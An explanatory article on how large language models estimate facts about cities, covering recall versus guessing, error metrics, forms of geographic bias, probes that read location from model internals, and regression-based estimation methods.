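# How large language models estimate facts about cities, and how the errors differ between places

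## What it means to ask a language model for a fact about a city

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, including encyclopaedias, news, forum posts, government reports and travel blogs. Much of that writing is about places, so people ask the program for the population of a suburb, the typical income in a district, the length of a commute, or whether a neighbourhood is safe. The number it gives is sometimes a published statistic, but often it is an estimate of something nobody has measured in that place. These estimates are better for some places than for others.

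Suppose a planner asks a model without web search what share of Lyon's residents live within 500 metres of a rapid transit stop. Verbavatz and Barthelemy (2020), in *Access to mass rapid transit in OECD urban areas*, put the share at 29.56 per cent, using a method that anyone with the same files can repeat. They laid a grid of population estimates over the Lyon urban area, drew a 500-metre circle around every tram, metro and rail stop, added up the people inside the circles and divided by the total population of about 1.96 million.

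If a language model outputs "about 30 per cent", it has not done this calculation. It may have recalled the figure from training text that included the table from that paper or a page repeating it. It may have inferred the figure from related facts, for instance that Lyon has a metro and trams, and that several other French cities with trams have figures between 20 and 30 per cent. Or it may have guessed, producing a number of the right form and a believable size without using any information about Lyon.

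All three answers read alike, but they go wrong in different ways. A recalled figure was once measured, but it may be out of date. An inferred figure is as good as the facts and reasoning behind it. A guess can also be close to the truth if Lyon happens to be a typical city, and then it looks like knowledge. So a correct answer for Lyon is weak evidence that the model will be right about the next city on the planner's list, especially if nobody has published a figure for that city.

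### Telling recall, inference and guessing apart

Models sometimes infer an answer rather than recall it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in the company's own model, Claude. The researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They saw the model first activate an internal representation of Dallas being in Texas, then connect it to Austin being the capital of Texas. When they swapped the Texas representation for a Californian one, the answer changed to Sacramento, which would not have happened if the model had simply memorised the answer to the question.

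Because most people can't look inside a model, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, classify facts by the model's behaviour. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers each of four differently worded questions correctly more than half the time. Two of these questions give the answer and ask for the subject. By this standard, a model could have encoded the figure for Lyon, and so complete the sentence in the original paper, but still fail when the planner asks for it in plain words. Calderon and colleagues put facts that a model can't supply in context but gets right after writing out some reasoning in a separate category. They treat these answers as less reliable because they may come from inference or educated guessing.

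Recall and inference are hard to separate, though. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that this helps even with simple questions that don't require reasoning. Writing down related facts first seems to help a model recall the stored answer, but if some of those facts are false, the answer is more likely to be false too. So when a model lists Lyon's tram lines and then gives a percentage, it may be deriving the number from the list, or the list may have helped it recall the number, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the outside.

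Guessing is sometimes easier to detect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Answers that vary this much are a good sign of guessing, but a consistent answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model that outputs 30 per cent for Lyon on every try may output 30 per cent for every other European city too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *What can LLM tell us about cities?* that where a model lacks knowledge, its output tends to be either random or generic. A planner can check for random output by repeating the question and for generic output by asking about other cities.

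### How text turns into knowledge

A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the real fragment more probable. It repeats this across all the training text. Information about Lyon helps the model predict the words after "the population of Lyon is about", so over time the weights come to carry some of that information. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

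*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering one particular sentence that says so. A model that has only memorized the sentence can't recall the fact when the wording changes. The researchers also trained small models on biographies of invented people and tracked what they learned. The models first learned the overall distribution of values, such as which birthplaces and employers occur and how often. Progress then stalled, and it stalled for longer when the data contained more people. Only after that did the models begin to link particular values to particular names, and at the same time they started making confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in the data.

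The same order probably holds for real cities, although real training text is far messier than text about invented people. A model learns what transit shares look like in general well before it learns Lyon's, and for many cities it may never learn more than the general pattern.

Models tend to make more errors on facts that appear rarely in their training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, the rate of made-up answers after this first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The population of Lyon also appears often, but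 its 500-metre transit share appears rarely.

The planner gets a number rather than an admission of ignorance partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* exceeded 75 per cent.

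According to Anthropic, Claude declines to answer by default, and a signal for a familiar name switches that default off. The signal sometimes fires when only the name is familiar, and the model then makes up an answer. Questions about cities seem especially prone to this error because city names are nearly always familiar.

### Why planners and researchers ask anyway

Researchers ask language models for facts about cities because the data are often missing, expensive or impossible to compare. Our World in Data's *Share of city residents with convenient access to public transport* (2026), which republishes the official United Nations indicator, has values only for 2020. It warns that sources differ between countries, and that informal transport, which carries a large part of daily travel in many cities, is often unmapped, so the figures may understate real access. Building a consistent dataset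 instead requires gathering data from many agencies in many languages. Records of how people move around are even harder to get, and *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) gives their limited availability to researchers and public agencies as the reason to find out whether a language model could stand in for them.

Li and colleagues would not base a rigorous finding on a model's numbers, but they think that where no data exist, some insight is better than none and can help test a hypothesis. That seems right, but researchers can check a model's estimates only in cities where someone has taken measurements, and people want them for cities where nobody has. A model that is accurate in the first group may not be accurate in the second, because the cities that publish plenty of statistics are quite likely also the ones that people write plenty about.

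### Scoring an answer

Scoring an estimate requires a reference value, a figure measured by a census, a survey or a sensor. That value can depend heavily on how the measure is defined. For Barcelona, Verbavatz and Barthelemy find that 65 per cent of residents live within one kilometre of rapid transit. The Institute for Transportation and Development Policy, which introduced the measure in *People Near Transit* (2016), had 76 per cent. Most of the difference comes from where the city's edge is drawn. When Verbavatz and Barthelemy applied their own method to the urban core alone, they got 74 per cent. Leaving out suburban trains lowers Boston's figure from 31 per cent to 17. The United Nations indicator uses another definition. It includes buses, measures distance along streets rather than in a straight line, and allows 500 metres for a bus or tram but one kilometre for metro and rail.

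A model that outputs 51 per cent for Lyon may be recalling a real figure for a different measure, because Lyon's share within one kilometre is 50.85 per cent.

With reference values in hand, there are two common ways to score a whole set of estimates. Root mean square error, or RMSE, measures how far off the numbers are:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (estimate − reference value)² )

Here *n* is the number of cities. The RMSE is in the same units as the quantity being estimated, so an RMSE of 10 on transit shares means a typical miss of about ten percentage points. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one absurd answer can raise the RMSE sharply.

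Rank correlation ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. One ranks the cities by reference value, ranks them again by estimate, and correlates the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, the formula for Spearman's ρ comes down to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n (n² − 1) )

where *d* is the difference between a city's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly reversed. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, prefer this measure because they ask models for ratings on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. A model has no way of knowing what a 5.1 should mean for a given topic, so only the order of its ratings is worth testing.

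The two measures can disagree completely. Here are five invented cities, with the percentage of residents near transit.

| City | Reference value | Estimate | Error | Rank on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 25 | +17 | 5 |
| Brack | 15 | 34 | +19 | 4 |
| Corley | 24 | 45 | +21 | 3 |
| Dunmere | 37 | 57 | +20 | 2 |
| Eskwith | 56 | 78 | +22 | 1 |

The model ranks all five cities correctly, so ρ is 1, but every number it gives is badly wrong. The squared errors add up to 1,975, so their mean is 395, and the square root gives an RMSE of 19.9 points. Someone who knew nothing about the individual cities and guessed the true average, 28, for all five would get a lower RMSE of 17.0, even though those guesses can't distinguish Alder from Eskwith.

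Which score matters depends on the task. A planner deciding which city to help first can use the model's ranking as it is, but one estimating how many people lack a nearby stop would be misled in all five cities. The ranking can also help the second planner if a few reference values are available, because comparing the estimates with them would reveal the constant excess. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate lowers the RMSE to 1.7. Estimates can also be close to the true values but in the wrong order, because very small errors are enough to reorder cities whose true shares are within a point or two of each other.

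### Four forms of geographic bias

Manvi and colleagues define geographic bias as systemic error in predictions about places. They treat it as misrepresentation when the topic is measurable, like population density, and as stereotype when the topic is subjective and sensitive, like how attractive the residents are. This distinction is useful, but each category covers quite different faults, and some faults are not prediction errors. We therefore distinguish four kinds of fault, using invented examples.

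- An accuracy gap means larger errors for some kinds of place than for others. A model misses the population of European cities by 3 per cent on average and that of West African cities by 20, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.
- Directional error means repeated over- or underestimation of one kind of place. A model puts incomes in rural counties too low nearly every time.
- Wealth-linked judgement means that a rating of a place or its people follows local wealth where no fact supports the rating. A model rates the residents of a rich district as more honest than those of a poor one.
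- A visibility gap means that real places are missing from a model's answers. A traveller asks for neighbourhoods worth visiting and gets the same six on every try, never the equally lively seventh.

These four forms classify bias by what an observer can see, whereas Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, classify it mostly by where it comes from. Two of their five types are availability bias, which favours places with a lot of easily collected text, and proxy bias, which substitutes something countable, such as Michelin stars, for a quality that is hard to measure. One cause can contribute to several of the four forms, but a finding about one form may not apply to the others.

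An accuracy gap is different from a directional error. Errors of +20 and −20 per cent in West African cities make a large accuracy gap, but they average out to zero, so there is no directional error. In the table above, the estimates are too high everywhere by nearly the same amount, so there is a directional error but little accuracy gap. Neither pattern shows how the model would rate people's honesty, and a model could get every population right and still rank residents by income.

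Wealth-linked judgement needs particular care because many true facts also vary with wealth. Estimates of household income, for example, should be higher in rich districts. A safety rating that rises with income may partly reflect recorded crime, and it shows this bias only to the extent that the rise is larger than the crime figures support. Honesty ratings have no reference value to subtract, so a researcher has to check whether they track an index of wealth, when they should not track anything.

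None of these tests can detect a visibility gap. If a model never mentions a neighbourhood, there is no estimate to include in the RMSE or to rank. The model may still give a good figure when someone asks about that neighbourhood by name. To find the gap, a researcher has to ask an open question and compare the answers with an independent list of the places that exist.

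## How models represent where places are

Location is among the easiest facts to check a model on, because every city has exact coordinates to compare against. Other estimates also depend on it, since a model that confuses Lyon with a city in another country will probably get Lyon's incomes and transport wrong too. Researchers test this knowledge by asking the model where a place is, or by trying to read the location from the numbers inside the model.

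### Reading a location from inside a model

When a model processes a name such as "Lyon", it turns the name into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of stages called layers. The list at a given layer is the model's internal state. In Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. Some weighted sum of these numbers may rise and fall with latitude. A linear probe is a simple regression used to find such a sum.

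Most of this research starts from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Feed the model a place name, and save the internal state at the last fragment of the name. Repeat for 39,585 places around the world, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea.
2. Set aside a share of the places for testing.
3. On the remaining places, fit a regression that predicts latitude as w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , where the *h*'s are the numbers in the internal state and the *w*'s are the regression's own coefficients. Do the same for longitude. A penalty on large coefficients discourages the regression from simply memorising the training places.
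4. Apply the regression to the places set aside, and compare its predictions with their true coordinates.

The language model doesn't change, so if the predictions are good for places that weren't used to fit the regression, the information must already have been in the model's internal states. Gurnee and Tegmark score the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every place the average coordinates.

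| Llama 2 version | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| 13 billion weights | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

The world results are impressive for a program trained only on text, although the list leaves out obscure places by including only those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The New York results are much weaker, and they matter more to anyone asking about neighbourhoods. The New York list includes schools, churches, bridges and housing projects, and Gurnee and Tegmark blame the low scores on how obscure most of them are. They expect that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

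The high world scores could also arise if the model's internal state contained only a separate signal for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan". The regression could then attach the right coordinates to each signal and put every place at the centre of its country. That would score well because most countries are small compared with the world, even though the model itself would contain no map of where the countries are.

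To test whether the model's internal states hold more than which country a place is in, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the regression's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A score of 0 is best and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving countries out raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. That is still far from chance, so the states seem to hold more than country membership, although signals for larger regions could explain some of the result. When they left out a borough of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, so very little of what the regression had found in the rest of the city carried over.

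*World Properties without World Models* (2026) takes the objection further. In its tests, a predictor given only an item's group explains 96 to 100 per cent of the variance, and within groups the language models do only modestly better than a baseline built from word associations. The paper allows that models may have an internal map but argues that accurate probes can't prove it, which seems right. A high score on a worldwide list of places therefore gives little reason to trust a model on the differences between two districts of one city.

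### Why text contains a map at all

Nearby places turn up together in writing more often than distant ones. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that this habit is enough to produce readable coordinates. They assume that

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

where P(i, j) is how often two names appear close together, P(i) and P(j) are how often each appears, and C depends only on distance. They then prove, for places on a regular grid, that a very simple program which learns only from such pair counts will represent the names in a way that lets a linear probe recover their positions. Real places don't lie on a grid, so for the 48 contiguous US states they computed the predicted pattern numerically. It agreed well with the patterns in simple word models and in a large language model.

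Two names don't have to appear together in text for a model to represent them as close. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between months from the word counts, the months still arranged themselves in a circle, because words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. They argue that geography works the same way. Two Alpine villages never mentioned together could still end up close to each other in a model, because both appear near words about snow and mountain passes.

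The theory also predicts that broad position is easier to read than fine position. The strongest patterns in the internal states vary slowly across the map, roughly like a gradient from east to west, while weaker patterns carry local detail. If a probe uses the *r* strongest patterns, its squared error on a two-dimensional map shrinks roughly as 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many patterns. This prediction fits the gap between the world and New York scores, though the obscurity of the New York names may explain as much of the gap.

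### Larger models have better but more uneven maps

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran the same kind of probe on many older models, some of them tiny. The probe recovered a recognisable world map even from the small ones, and accuracy rose steadily with size in nearly every model family. Larger models also have longer internal states, which give the regression more inputs. They ruled this out as the sole cause by padding the states with copies of themselves, which made the scores slightly worse.

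Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but the accuracy gap between countries widened in relative terms. Godey and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when a few countries have nearly all of it. The coefficient rose with model size, which can happen even when errors fall everywhere. If the error falls from 10 to 2 in one country and from 20 to 8 in another, the second country's error goes from twice the first's to four times as large.

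The worst errors were in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries mentioned more often in the training text, while a place's population made no detectable difference. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

In a later replication, *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) used Gurnee and Tegmark's place list with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, and trained the probe to predict a position in three dimensions instead of latitude and longitude. The predictions form a globe. On average they miss the true position by 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth, which is about the distance from Paris to Berlin.

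That average excludes about 7,000 of the 40,000 places. Before training the probe, jacob_drori asked the model which country each place was in and dropped the ones it got wrong. The model presumably represents the positions of these places least accurately. If the probe's average error on them had been 1,500 miles (an invented figure), the average for the full list would be about 700 miles. The filter makes sense for studying the form the model's knowledge takes, but it leaves out places about which the model has little knowledge.

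### Maps drawn from a model's answers

Tests that ask a model directly for coordinates have the same problem with missing cases. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked several early models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. With one wording, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave usable coordinates for 31 per cent of the cities, with a mean error of 386 kilometres. With another, it gave them for 89 per cent, with a mean error of 864 kilometres. When the prompt included three worked examples, it answered for 99 per cent, and the mean error rose to between 1,069 and 1,634 kilometres. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that the examples led the model to answer for cities it had little information about.

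In 2025 an independent experimenter drew maps by asking models a much simpler question, whether a given location was land or water. The experimenter asked each model about every point on a grid covering the globe, usually with points two degrees apart. At that spacing, each map takes about 16,000 separate questions. Where possible, the shade of each point shows how much probability the model gave to "land" compared with "water".

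The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion weights, answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion weights, rough blobs for the Americas and Oceania had separated from Eurasia. Larger versions added Africa and South America, and the best of the big models drew fairly crisp coastlines. Even the early blobs were smooth. The models gave similar answers for neighbouring points, so they were filling in the areas between places in their training data. If they had only memorised the coordinates of cities, they should have produced specks of land around those cities and noise elsewhere. Filling in also erases small features, and several models joined Madagascar to the African mainland.

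The models probably contain more geographic information than these maps show. Many people could sketch a world map but couldn't say whether 14° south, 52° east is in the sea. Further training also affects the maps. A version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for programming produced a much worse map than the ordinary model of the same size.

Newer models handle coordinates better, but they still make many mistakes. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on calculations with bare coordinates and on tasks that also need knowledge of places, such as picking out the one Mexican town among four European ones. The five OpenAI models did best as a family, averaging 66.0 per cent on the calculations and 70.7 per cent on the other tasks. Most models scored higher on the tasks that need knowledge of places. The exceptions were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest reasoning models of 2025, which did better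 on the calculations.

### What compression and tuning do to French cities

The version of a model that people run often differs from the one its developer first trained. Many people compress the model to fit on cheaper hardware, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves 16 possible values per weight instead of 65,536. Developers also apply instruction tuning, extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) measured the effects of compression and instruction tuning for the 1,000 most populous municipalities in metropolitan France, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

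When asked for coordinates directly, the best model, an uncompressed Mistral with 24 billion weights, was off by 87 kilometres on average. Some Mistral and Llama models left the minus sign off western longitudes, which mirrored Brittany to the other side of the Greenwich meridian. Brest is at about 4.5° west, so this mistake moves it some 660 kilometres east. Even if the digits are correct, a map of the answers can suggest that the model has no information about where Brest is.

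Decoupes and Guille also trained probes on 100 of the cities and tested them on the other 900. Compressing a model to 4 bits made its probes less accurate every time. The compressed models with 70 and 72 billion weights did no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion, and sometimes did worse. The two largest models were tested only in compressed form, so their accuracy at full precision is unknown, and other compression methods may reduce accuracy less. Still, Decoupes and Guille's advice to pick the largest model that fits without compression seems sensible for this kind of question.

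Instruction tuning had a less consistent effect. It made location harder to read from the Llama models but made no clear difference to most of the Mistral and Qwen models. The tuned Llama models may still have kept the knowledge in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Among the smallest models, only the tuned versions followed the request well enough to give usable coordinates.

Probes also worked much better when the prompt asked where the city was than when it contained only the name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that asking made almost no difference. This is probably because Decoupes and Guille read the last layer, where the model is preparing its next word, and location helps little with that unless the prompt asks for it. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern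 in models that take photographs as input. The location signal stalled or faded in the later layers unless the prompt included a question about location. With the question, R² reached 0.88 for landmarks in a Qwen model.

### Distorted distances

A map can also be wrong about which places are close together. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, compared the distance between cities on the ground with the distance between their representations in ten models, from the 2018 model BERT to Llama 3 8B. They combined the two in an index:

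distortion = (1 + distance in the model) / (1 + distance on the ground)

The ground distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the index is close to 1 when the two distances match. If two cities are 0.1 apart on the ground and 0.4 apart in the model, the index is (1 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.1), or about 1.27, which means the model represents them as too far apart.

In the models' representations, cities in Oceania were close to the rest of the world despite their remoteness, while cities in Eastern Europe, Africa and parts of Southeast Asia were isolated. Decoupes and colleagues suspect that cities in the isolated regions rarely appear alongside their neighbours in the training text, which fits Karkada and colleagues' account of where the map comes from.

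A high index shows that a model represents a city as unlike its neighbours, but it does not show that the model has the city's location wrong. The index compares whole representations, which also carry language, politics, wealth and everything else the model associates with a city. Sydney's representation may be close to London's because people write about the two cities in similar ways, and a probe could still find the right longitude for both.

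Models also lack a fixed threshold for what counts as close. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when a multiple-choice question names three candidate districts, the distance at which a model switches from "close" to "far" depends on which districts are named. The models also handled distance less well at continental scale.

### Whether the model uses the map

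A probe can extract the latitude of Lyon from a model's internal state, but the model may not use that information when it answers questions about Lyon. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the internal state and seeing whether the answers change.

Gurnee and Tegmark switched off single units that respond to location in the smallest Llama 2 model. With one of them off, the model got worse at completing some sentences. In one that described Mount Etna as among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the sentences where predictions worsened most, so the result shows that the model uses the unit in some contexts, but not how much it depends on that unit.

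In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited how GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion weights, represents a city's location. They moved the model's internal state for the city in 80 small steps, either toward or away from the state that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates. They then had the model complete a sentence about which country the city is in. Moving the state away reduced accuracy almost to zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

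The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing a state far enough in a bad direction may also break other things. A better test is whether the answer changes to the intended new place. When Chen and colleagues shifted the model's representation of Tokyo toward Buenos Aires, a separate classifier reading the model's last layer scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan lower, but the change was too small to alter its answer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that such edits should be judged by the probability the model assigns to a given answer, not by the true country.

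Edits have worked better in artificial settings. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), changing the position represented inside a model trained on taxi routes made its next turn fit the new position in 93 per cent of cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that edits to the middle layers redirected a model's answers in an abstract movement task, while edits to the last layers had almost no effect. This is another reason to interpret probes of the final layer cautiously.

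There is less evidence for real places. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave the small model Gemma 2 2B sentences that placed each of 249 British towns a stated distance from an unnamed city. They overwrote part of the model's internal state with the state from a sentence that had "near" in place of the distance. The swap changed the predicted city most when it replaced the state at the number in early layers, and the effect was generally larger for distances in the hundreds of miles. So the model uses the stated distance, but the results are preliminary and don't show whether it uses anything like a map.

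A model may often not need a single coordinate system to answer questions about where places are. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, used edits to study how models answer questions about relations that nobody has stated directly, including relations between invented names. The models mostly stored links between pairs of items and chained them together to answer a question, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system beforehand. If real cities work the same way, a model could hold a readable latitude for Lyon but still use remembered links between Lyon and Marseille to decide which is farther north.

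## Ways of getting an urban estimate out of a model

A user can often get more information about a city from a language model than its plain answer contains. The methods below differ mainly in how many reference values the user must already have.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Reference values needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct asking | Name of the place, quantity and unit | A number in that unit | None |
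| Rating | Description of the place, and a topic | A score from 0.0 to 9.9 | None |
| Related ratings and a regression | Ratings of several features of each place | A number in the wanted unit | Usually dozens or more |
| Internal states and a regression | The model's internal state for each place | A number in the wanted unit | A few dozen |
| Map data and fine-tuning | Coordinates, address and nearby places | A score from 0.0 to 9.9 | 100 to 10,000 |
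| Signs for a regression | Descriptions of data sources, such as night lights | A plus or minus for each source | 3 to 5 |

### Asking for a number or a rating

In direct asking, the user asks the model for the number itself. Li and colleagues use one template for every topic and require a fixed answer format, so a program can collect hundreds of answers. The wording can affect accuracy. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tried several kinds of prompt in *Revealing economic facts* and got the most accurate answers on average from an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was".

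A model needs the actual figure to complete that sentence well, but to give a rating it only needs to place Orange County correctly among other places. Manvi and colleagues give the model a location's coordinates, its address and the names of ten nearby places, then ask for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to all populated places on Earth. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, rated population density at 9.5 for a spot in Midtown Manhattan. Worldwide, its density ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with measured density.

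The rating becomes more informative if the user can see the model's probabilities. Before a model outputs a digit, it computes a probability for each possible one, and normally only the winner appears in the answer. Manvi and colleagues instead weight each possible first digit by its probability:

E = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Here p(6), for example, is the probability that the rating starts with a 6. Suppose the model gives one district probability 0.5 for a 6, 0.3 for a 7 and 0.2 for an 8. Then E = 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 6.7. For a second district, it gives 0.5 for a 6, 0.3 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 4, so E = 3.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 5.3. The most probable first digit is 6 for both districts, but the first district's weighted value is 1.4 higher.

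Weighting the ratings by the model's probabilities raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's density ratings and measured density from 0.76 to 0.84. Manvi and colleagues tried this on two models, and it helped both on every other topic with measured values. Some companies, however, don't disclose the probabilities. (The same prompt also produces ratings of residents' morality and intelligence that follow local wealth.) As with the probes, these worldwide scores don't show how well a model can rank the districts of one city.

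### Leaving the number to a regression

In feature extraction, researchers ask the language model about features related to the target figure instead of the figure itself. Li and colleagues first ask it which features of a city are likely to be related to the target. For the share of residents near rapid transit, the features were urban planning, road network quality, public transportation and government policy. They then ask it to rate each feature in each city from 0 to 10. Finally, they train a small statistical model on cities that have reference values to predict the target from the ratings.

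A model's rating of a related trait can help estimate a quantity even if that quantity never appears in the training text. Few people write about the hourly number of taxi trips in a New York zone, but many describe the Garment District as commercial and Arden Heights as residential. The Garment District has drop-offs in the morning and pick-ups in the evening, and Arden Heights has the opposite pattern. A rating of how commercial a zone is therefore gives some information about its traffic.

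A researcher can also feed the regression the model's internal state instead of its ratings. This is the linear probe from the previous section, trained to predict an unemployment rate instead of a latitude. It only works with open models, because the leading commercial providers don't give users access to internal states.

Buckmann and colleagues tested this regression on official statistics for US counties, British and German districts and EU regions. For their main results, its inputs were the 4,096 numbers in the 25th layer of Llama 3 8B. They kept whole states or countries out of the training data and tested on those, so the regression couldn't just reproduce values from neighbouring counties. For common statistics such as population, the model's written answers were as good as the regression or better. For less familiar ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue,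 the regression was much better, while the written answers bunched on a few values. With just 50 reference values, the regression was more accurate than the written answers on nearly every variable.

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models contain more information than their written answers show. Their comparison is somewhat uneven, because the regression on the model's internal state is fitted to reference values, while the model answers in words without them. They score both by rank correlation, so the regression can't do better just by correcting the scale. It could still do better by learning that poor counties have more overdue mortgages and then estimating poverty from the internal state, even if the model had stored nothing about mortgages. On the regional data, though, the regression did better when the prompt named the statistic and not just the county, so the internal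 state seems to contain information specific to the question.

They also estimated statistics without using reference values for them, by training a small neural network on the true values of other statistics and the model's own written answers for the wanted one. On average, the network's rank correlation was 7.2 percentage points higher than that of the written answers. In another experiment, they trained the regression on states and applied it to counties. This worked for most statistics, but for population the Llama-based estimates were worse than random.

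Long written reasoning did not consistently improve the estimates. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, used a median of 1,767 text fragments per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model it derives from. It did much better on the three county statistics hardest for the ordinary model, but the regression beat both models on most variables. Newer reasoning models may well do better.

### Adding a map to the prompt

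Coordinates alone give a model little information about a place. *GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to add each location's address and the ten nearest named places within 100 kilometres to the prompt, with distances and directions. The prompt for the Nigerian town of Manchok lists places including Jankasa, 9.1 kilometres to the north, and Kagoro, 12.0 kilometres to the west, followed by a request for asset wealth on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. The reference value is 2.1.

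They then fine-tune the model, training it further on prompts that include the correct value so that it learns what each point on the scale means for that topic. They score the results with r², the square of the ordinary correlation between estimates and reference values.

With 1,000 training examples for population density, GPT-3.5 reached an r² of 0.22 from coordinates alone and 0.73 from the full prompt. Removing the coordinates from the full prompt lowered r² only to 0.72, but removing the nearby places lowered it to 0.58. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the place names, probably because training text mentions places by name far more often than by coordinates.

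The map data alone might be enough for an estimate, since closely spaced places suggest dense settlement. To test this, Manvi and colleagues trained conventional statistical models on the same information, and also tried averaging the values at the five nearest training locations. For home values in US postal areas, again with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 scored 0.87 and the best alternative scored 0.59. For mean income, the scores were 0.55 and 0.22. Most of the difference must come from what GPT-3.5 had already learned. It may have recalled some of the figures, because data for US postal areas are easy to find online.

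Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples cost about $5 in 2023. An alternative is to put the ten nearest examples in the prompt, but this makes every question longer and more expensive, so Manvi and colleagues tested it on only 200 places. With these examples in the prompt, GPT-4 did nearly as well as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on home values (0.79 against 0.86) but much worse on US population (0.49 against 0.73).

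### Asking only which way the data point

In many countries, even 100 reference values are hard to find. *GeoReg* (Ahn, Han and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only three or five regions have them. The method starts from 26 measured features of every region, such as brightness at night, area of farmland and distance to the nearest airport. For each feature, the researchers ask GPT-3.5 five times whether it should correlate positively, negatively or not at all with the target in that country, and they use the majority answer. They label a feature as mixed if positive and negative tie, and drop it if the answer is no correlation. They never ask the model about a particular region.

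The estimate then comes from a regression:

estimate = k + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The *x*'s are the features, and the regression chooses *k* and the *β*'s to fit the few known regions. Each *β* must be positive for a feature labelled positive and negative for one labelled negative, but can take either sign for a mixed one. With only three known regions, the brightest might happen to have the fewest people, and a regression without this constraint would then give night light a negative coefficient.

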